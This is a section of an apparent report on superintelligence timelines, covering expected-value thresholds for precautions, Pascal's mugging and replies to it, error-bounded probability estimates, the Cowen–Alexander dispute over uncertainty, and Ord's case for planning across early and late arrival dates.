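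The chance of superintelligence by 2030 depends on chips, algorithms and how soon AI can take over research. The stakes affect it only through what people do, for example if frightened governments restrict the supply of chips. Apart from such effects, it is a mistake to raise the estimate because the outcome might be terrible, or to lower it because the outcome is unpleasant to think about.

Suppose a minister thinks superintelligence has a 3% chance of arriving by 2030, and a precaution is worth its cost only if that chance is above 5%. The minister starts saying 10% because 3% sounds too low for something so important. But the threshold is as low as 5% only because the stakes are high, so the minister has counted the stakes twice. The inflated figure can also mislead colleagues who use it for other decisions, such as whether to build a railway that will take twenty years to pay for itself.

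It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and lower a probability because acting on it seems absurd. Someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance may notice that this would be a reason to change careers or support unpopular laws, and decide that the chance must really be 0.1%. The drawbacks of those actions are a reason not to take them, but they aren't evidence about AI.

Williams treats the two questions separately. He thinks sceptics have to accept that they might be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

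### When a precaution pays

Let p be the credence that superintelligence arrives, L the loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared, r the share of that loss a precaution would prevent, and C the precaution's cost. On average, the precaution pays when

p × r × L > C

or, put another way, when

p > C / (r × L)

If a precaution costs 1 and cuts a loss of 200 by a tenth, it saves 20 if superintelligence arrives. The expected saving exceeds the cost when the probability of arrival is above 1/20, or 5%. The expected saving is 2 at a probability of 10% and 0.2 at 1%.

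| Change to the example | Probability above which the precaution pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 5% |
| It costs 4 instead of 1 | 20% |
| It costs 0.1 instead of 1 | 0.5% |
| It prevents 2% of the loss instead of 10% | 25% |
| The loss is 2,000 instead of 200 | 0.5% |
| It costs 25 instead of 1 | It never pays |

The loss, L, is an average over possible outcomes. If superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of causing a loss of 1,000 and otherwise does no harm, L is 200. Two people who agree about the date can therefore have different thresholds if one thinks superintelligence would be safer than the other does.

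Superintelligence could also bring large benefits, and a precaution that slows AI down would delay them. If the precaution in the example also means losing benefits worth 15 when superintelligence arrives, it saves 5 overall, and the threshold rises to 20%. If it means losing more than 20, no probability is high enough to justify it. Someone who is certain that superintelligence is coming can therefore consistently oppose a slowdown, even if someone who gives it a 10% chance supports one.

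Reversibility matters too. Suppose a government could recover 0.6 of the cost if superintelligence didn't arrive, perhaps by selling equipment and reassigning staff. It would then lose only 0.4 on a false alarm, and the precaution would pay when

p × (20 − 1) > (1 − p) × 0.4

which is true above about 2%. But if a false alarm did lasting damage, such as driving researchers abroad, and cost 4 in total, the threshold would be about 17%.

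### Pascal's mugging

The threshold keeps falling as the possible loss grows. If L were 200 trillion, the precaution in the example would be worth taking at a probability of one in 20 trillion. The rule therefore appears to let anyone control what we do by describing a large enough disaster.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers, and 3^^^^3 is far larger than 3^^^3, which is itself a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on) about 7.6 trillion levels high.

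The threat is almost certainly empty, but multiplying even a minute probability by that many deaths gives an enormous expected loss. One common formal method gives a hypothesis a lower prior probability the longer the computer program needed to describe it. This doesn't help, because a few more symbols can describe a vastly larger number, so the stakes grow much faster than the prior shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow such a calculation would give in to a threat that a person would laugh off. He said he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory solution.

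*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger first promises to return the next day with 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what the wallet holds. Pascal refuses, because he thinks a promise of 20,000 livres is much less likely to be kept than a promise of 100. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.

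That answer leads Pascal to hand over his wallet. Its contents are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return, which gives an expected return of 100 days. His mistake, if he made one, may have been to assign the same probability to every promise, when he had earlier thought larger promises less likely to be kept.

### Three ways to keep the wallet

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Bernoulli proposed it in 1714 for a puzzle about a game with an infinite expected prize. One of Monton's reasons is that we only live once. Choosing the highest expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to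 expect a one in 10 quadrillion chance to come up.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason, which is that our evidence is often too coarse for us to distinguish one extremely small probability from another. Someone who estimates a probability at one in 10 quadrillion could as easily have estimated one in 10 billion.

It is hard to decide how small a risk must be before we can ignore it, and over what period or how many repetitions to measure it. A 1% risk per century is a risk of about one in five billion per minute, so someone who considered each minute separately could ignore it forever. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road without looking carries a risk of injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who dismissed that risk once a day for fifty years would have about a 14% chance of being injured.

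Ignoring a possibility also affects other choices. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who has set its probability to zero will refuse any bet on it, even a tiny stake at enormous odds.

**Capping the value of outcomes** limits how much the mugger can offer. Suppose Pascal thought no amount of happiness could be worth more than a million times as much as one happy day. A one in 10 quadrillion chance of any reward would then be worth at most a ten-billionth of a happy day, so he would keep his wallet. The drawback is that when total value is already close to the cap, saving a billion more people adds almost nothing.

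**Pascal could assign lower probabilities to larger promises.** Making a promise a thousand times larger doesn't improve the offer if the promise also becomes a thousand times less likely to be kept. In a 2007 comment quoted in Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson noted that people were discussing a low prior for any situation in which huge numbers of people are hurt. A related idea, the leverage prior, gives a low probability to your being the one person who can affect so many others.

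But a low enough prior can outweigh good evidence as well as bad. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* raises the problem that the claim would then remain very improbable even after evidence that seems persuasive. If the prior is 1 in 10⁵⁰, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10²⁰ raises the probability only to 1 in 10³⁰.

The penalty is much milder for superintelligence. An official or a researcher who might affect everyone alive would start from a prior of about one in eight billion. A single piece of evidence can offset a prior that low. The newspaper report of a winning lottery number had a likelihood ratio of ten billion, and a letter appointing someone to run a country's AI agency could be equally strong evidence.

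### Wilkinson's case for paying

Some philosophers would follow expected value even when the probability is tiny. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defends the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy lives exist in the far future. Wilkinson admits that letting someone die for a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ seems wrong to him too, but thinks every way of avoiding that conclusion is worse.

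One of his arguments goes in small steps:

1. Start with saving one life for certain.
2. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better.
3. Lowering that chance by another millionth of itself, in return for vastly more lives, seems better again.
4. Keep going. After about 14 million steps the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, and it can go as low as you like.

If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some point no prize, however large, can make up for a very slightly lower chance of winning it. Wilkinson grants that many people would have little trouble accepting this.

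His stronger objection concerns ancient Egypt. It affects views that put a ceiling on total value, because they make the value of saving someone depend on how much good there already is. Suppose the value of n happy lives is n/(n + 1,000), which never exceeds 1. Suppose also that we can either save ten people for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 10,000.

| Happy lives elsewhere | Value of saving 10 for certain | Value of a 1% chance of saving 10,000 |
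|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0099 | 0.0091 |
| 100,000 | 0.00000098 | 0.0000089 |

In the first row the certain option is slightly better, and in the second the gamble is about nine times better. A person deciding what to do today would therefore have to find out how many people were happy in ancient Egypt, though they cannot affect those people. Other philosophers have challenged this argument, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends its premises against their objections.

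Wilkinson also answers the philosopher Nicholas Smith's argument for ignoring tiny probabilities. Smith thinks any decision rule must allow a small margin of error, because people can't calculate exactly. So if we may ignore an outcome whose probability is zero, we may also ignore one whose probability is just above zero. Wilkinson replies that the new limit would need its own margin, and so would the next one, until we could ignore everything.

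Following expected value leaves people open to Pascal's mugger, ignoring tiny probabilities requires an arbitrary cutoff, and putting a ceiling on value makes present choices depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* describes a middle position from Christian Tarsney. Tarsney argues that because we are already very unsure how much good there is in the world, it can be reasonable, though not compulsory, to ignore a small enough chance of an extreme result.

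### Is early superintelligence a case of this kind?

A 1% chance is a hundred trillion times as large as the chance for which Pascal hands over his wallet in the thought experiment. None of these philosophers needs a special rule for probabilities of 1%, 10% or 50%. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes the way people now use "Pascal's mugging" to object to any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes, which is a different and much weaker objection than the original.

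Ordinary safety work deals with far smaller risks. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots train for engine failure and plan for it before every take-off. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to threaten humanity, though the chance of one hitting the Earth is about one in a million to one in ten million per century. The essay suggests that risks of one in a million or higher shouldn't count as Pascalian.

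A 1% chance may feel negligible. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and another in which many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Such intuitions are unreliable at 1%, so they give us little reason to dismiss a 1% chance of superintelligence.

But the comparison with planes is limited, because wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing one isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies a sacrifice of any size for a one in a million chance of a very large benefit; the sacrifice still has to pass the threshold.

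The chance that one person's action makes a difference can also be tiny when the probability of the event is not. Suppose a $1 billion programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. A $1,000 donation pays for a millionth of the programme, so it lowers the chance by about one in 100 million. If the whole programme is worthwhile, it would be a mistake to call the donation a case of Pascal's mugging, since any programme can be divided into shares that small.

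That donation would save 80 lives on average, counting only the eight billion people now alive. If the programme were a thousand times less effective, the same $1,000 would save 0.08 lives, or one life for every $12,500. Wilkinson quotes a 2019 estimate that one malaria charity prevents a young child's death for about $3,700. Whether the donation is a good one therefore depends on how well the programme works, which can be judged without multiplying by trillions of future people.

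Arguments that depend on trillions of future people deserve more suspicion. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub argues that Pascal should buy him a pint, using plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance that everyday actions could affect it. An argument about superintelligence is similar if it works only because so many people might live in the future, and would work just as well at a probability of one in a quadrillion.

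Another difference is how well anyone knows the probability. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that even a one in a trillion chance isn't Pascalian if it comes from good data, such as asteroid records, while a made-up number could be wrong by many powers of ten. The evidence behind credences about superintelligence is stronger than the mugger's word but much weaker than aviation statistics. The essay's author replied that weak evidence is a reason to lower the estimate, perhaps a great deal, and then to take the lower estimate seriously. Someone who has already lowered an estimate from 10% to 1% because the evidence is weak shouldn't also ignore the 1% on those grounds.

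### How low an estimate can go

Some people argue that the chance of early superintelligence really is one in a billion. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why such estimates are usually too low, writing about risks like the possibility that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. When an expert calculates that a risk is one in a billion, that is the risk only if the calculation is right, and the expert may have made a mistake.

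Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a sound argument would make the chance of superintelligence by 2035 one in a billion. The argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and if it is, superintelligence by 2035 has a 10% chance. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. That is a million times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Making the argument's conclusion even stronger, say one in a trillion, would change almost nothing. Checking the argument would help more. If reviewers cut the chance of a flaw to 0.1%, the total would fall to 0.01%.

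Experts do make such mistakes. The designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo expected one form of lithium in it to add little to the explosion. It added a great deal, making the bomb about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. Checking the arithmetic more carefully would not have corrected their assumption about the lithium.

The 10% is easy to misjudge. Finding a flaw in an argument against X doesn't show that X is true, so we should go back to what we would have believed without the argument. Someone who would then give superintelligence by 2035 a 2% chance gets a total of 0.02%. The formula doesn't help the mugger either, because even if Pascal's argument against magic powers has a flaw, it's still fantastically unlikely that the mugger has them.

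The formula also limits confidence in early dates. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 99.9% probability of superintelligence by 2030, but the model has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case the probability is 30%. The overall probability is then 0.999 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 86%.

### Alexander and Cowen on great uncertainty

Another way to dismiss the possibility is to say that nobody knows anything about it. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen published an essay on the future of AI, which also appeared as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). Cowen wrote that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring, and that nobody can foresee AI's longer-term effects either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He considered human extinction caused by AI a distant possibility,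 as he did every other future.

Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, describes the fallacy as saying that a situation is completely uncertain and concluding that it will be fine. He thinks people had long made the same mistake about timelines by treating their ignorance of when advanced AI would arrive as a reason to think it was far away.

Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but this would hardly be reassuring. He then tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work:

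- **Base rates.** About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have failed to kill everyone. But Alexander counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent human-like species replaced its predecessor, so a different choice of past cases gives the opposite answer.
- **Counting scenarios.** If extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, it might seem to have a 1% chance. But the outcomes aren't equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more harmless ones.
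- **Demanding proof.** Some doctors said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people. There was no evidence that it didn't, either.

The second point also counts against Cowen's claim that each specific scenario is unlikely. If there are a hundred scenarios with a 1% chance each, and thirty of them end badly, the chance of a bad ending is 30%. Mowshowitz made a similar objection in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He thinks that once AI is more capable than people, most outcomes are bad, so the danger doesn't depend on any one scenario.

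Cowen called Alexander's account "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said it ignored his main point, that AI is coming anyway. He said it also ignored competition from China and the idea that people can't make AI much safer until they have seen more of it. It also left out Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign a meaningful probability. In the original essay, Cowen imagined readers asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. He answered that carrying on as before wasn't an option, because the stable world of recent decades was ending anyway.

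Much of Cowen's case is therefore about what precautions can achieve. If a pause in one country only lets another take the lead, it prevents almost none of the loss, and no probability of that loss is high enough to justify the pause. Cowen supports research into making AI reliably do what people want, and has helped to fund it. This is consistent with his view because the research is cheap and doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI. Alexander's criticism is a sound objection to using ignorance to lower the probability, but it doesn't show that a pause would work.

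Alexander goes too far in the other direction when he writes that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a 50% chance. Someone who knows nothing about AI could apply that rule to superintelligence arriving by 2030, arriving from 2031 to 2040, and arriving later or never, and the three chances would add up to 150%. A person who knows nothing can't assign probabilities without first deciding how to divide up the possibilities, and they need reasons for dividing them that way.

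Treating uncertainty as a reason for alarm is the same mistake in reverse. A commenter on Mowshowitz's reply observed that if we really were radically uncertain about how safe AI is, optimists should become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Similarly, more uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive makes both early and late dates more likely. Forecasters A and B, from the beginning of the report, share a median of 2034, but A is much less certain. A gives a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2029, compared with B's 5%, and a 35% chance of arrival after 2044 or never, compared with B's 10%.

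The mere possibility of a disaster isn't enough to justify acting to prevent it. We also can't rule out that a ban on advanced AI would lead to a war or prevent a cure for the next pandemic. A rule against any choice that might end in catastrophe would therefore forbid both banning advanced AI and allowing it.

### Planning for early and late dates

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, argued in 2026 that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He forecast when AI would both be doubling the pace of science and technology and be able to take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median date was 2038, but his 80% range ran from three to 100 years away.

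Ord thinks a single date is especially bad for planning. At the time, Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive during the current American presidential term, a 35% chance that it would arrive during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later. A plan made only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of being for the wrong one.

The date of arrival matters because the world will change before then. Ord thinks that by 2035 there could be different leading AI companies, a strong Chinese chip industry, high unemployment and much more public anger about AI. Plans that depend on particular people in today's governments and companies would be much less useful then, and laws that are politically impossible now might pass easily.

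Some of the most valuable projects also take years. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. Because he gave transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

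The same calculation is less favourable for people who expect AI sooner. If Forecaster A's probability is spread evenly between 2029 and 2034, A gives superintelligence a 38% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, so a book begun now keeps 62% of its value. For B, it keeps 77%. For someone who puts the chance of superintelligence arriving in those five years at 70%, it keeps only 30%, so a project would have to be more than three times as valuable as the alternatives to justify the wait.

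Spreading effort across possible arrival dates works because the first money spent on a problem usually does more good than the last. In an invented example, emergency measures help only if superintelligence arrives by 2029, and long-term projects help only if it arrives later. Spending half the budget on either one achieves 71% of the benefit of spending all of it there.

| Plan | Benefit if early | Benefit if late | Average with a 5% chance of early arrival | Average with a 30% chance | Average with a 50% chance |
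|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emergency measures | 100 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 50 |
| All long-term projects | 0 | 100 | 95 | 70 | 50 |
| Half and half | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| One-fifth emergency, four-fifths long-term | 45 | 89 | 87 | 76 | 67 |

The last plan always scores close to the best in the table, even though it was made without knowing which probability is right. If success in the early case matters twice as much, perhaps because less of the world will be ready, an even split does better. At a 30% chance of early arrival, the even split scores 92 and the last plan 89. The higher stakes change which plan is best, but they don't change the probability of early arrival.

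One reply to Ord is that people who already work on AI safety should still concentrate on early arrival, because it is more dangerous and today's world is easier to plan for. Work meant for early arrival also often remains useful later, while a book or a new field of research is no help if superintelligence arrives before it can have an effect. If emergency measures kept half their value in the late case, spending everything on them would score 65 at a 30% chance of early arrival, much closer to the 70 for long-term projects.

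Ord worries that such a focus would do harm if arrival turned out to be late. People would have skipped the training and institution-building that take a decade to produce results, and might have lost the public's trust by warning of something that hadn't happened. He thinks governments and universities mostly make the opposite mistake and should do more to prepare for early arrival.

Individuals face the same choice on a smaller scale. A 35-year-old who stops paying into a pension because they expect superintelligence has more money to spend now. But if Forecaster A is right, there is a 35% chance that superintelligence won't have arrived by the end of 2044, when that person will be 53 and will have missed eighteen years of pension contributions.
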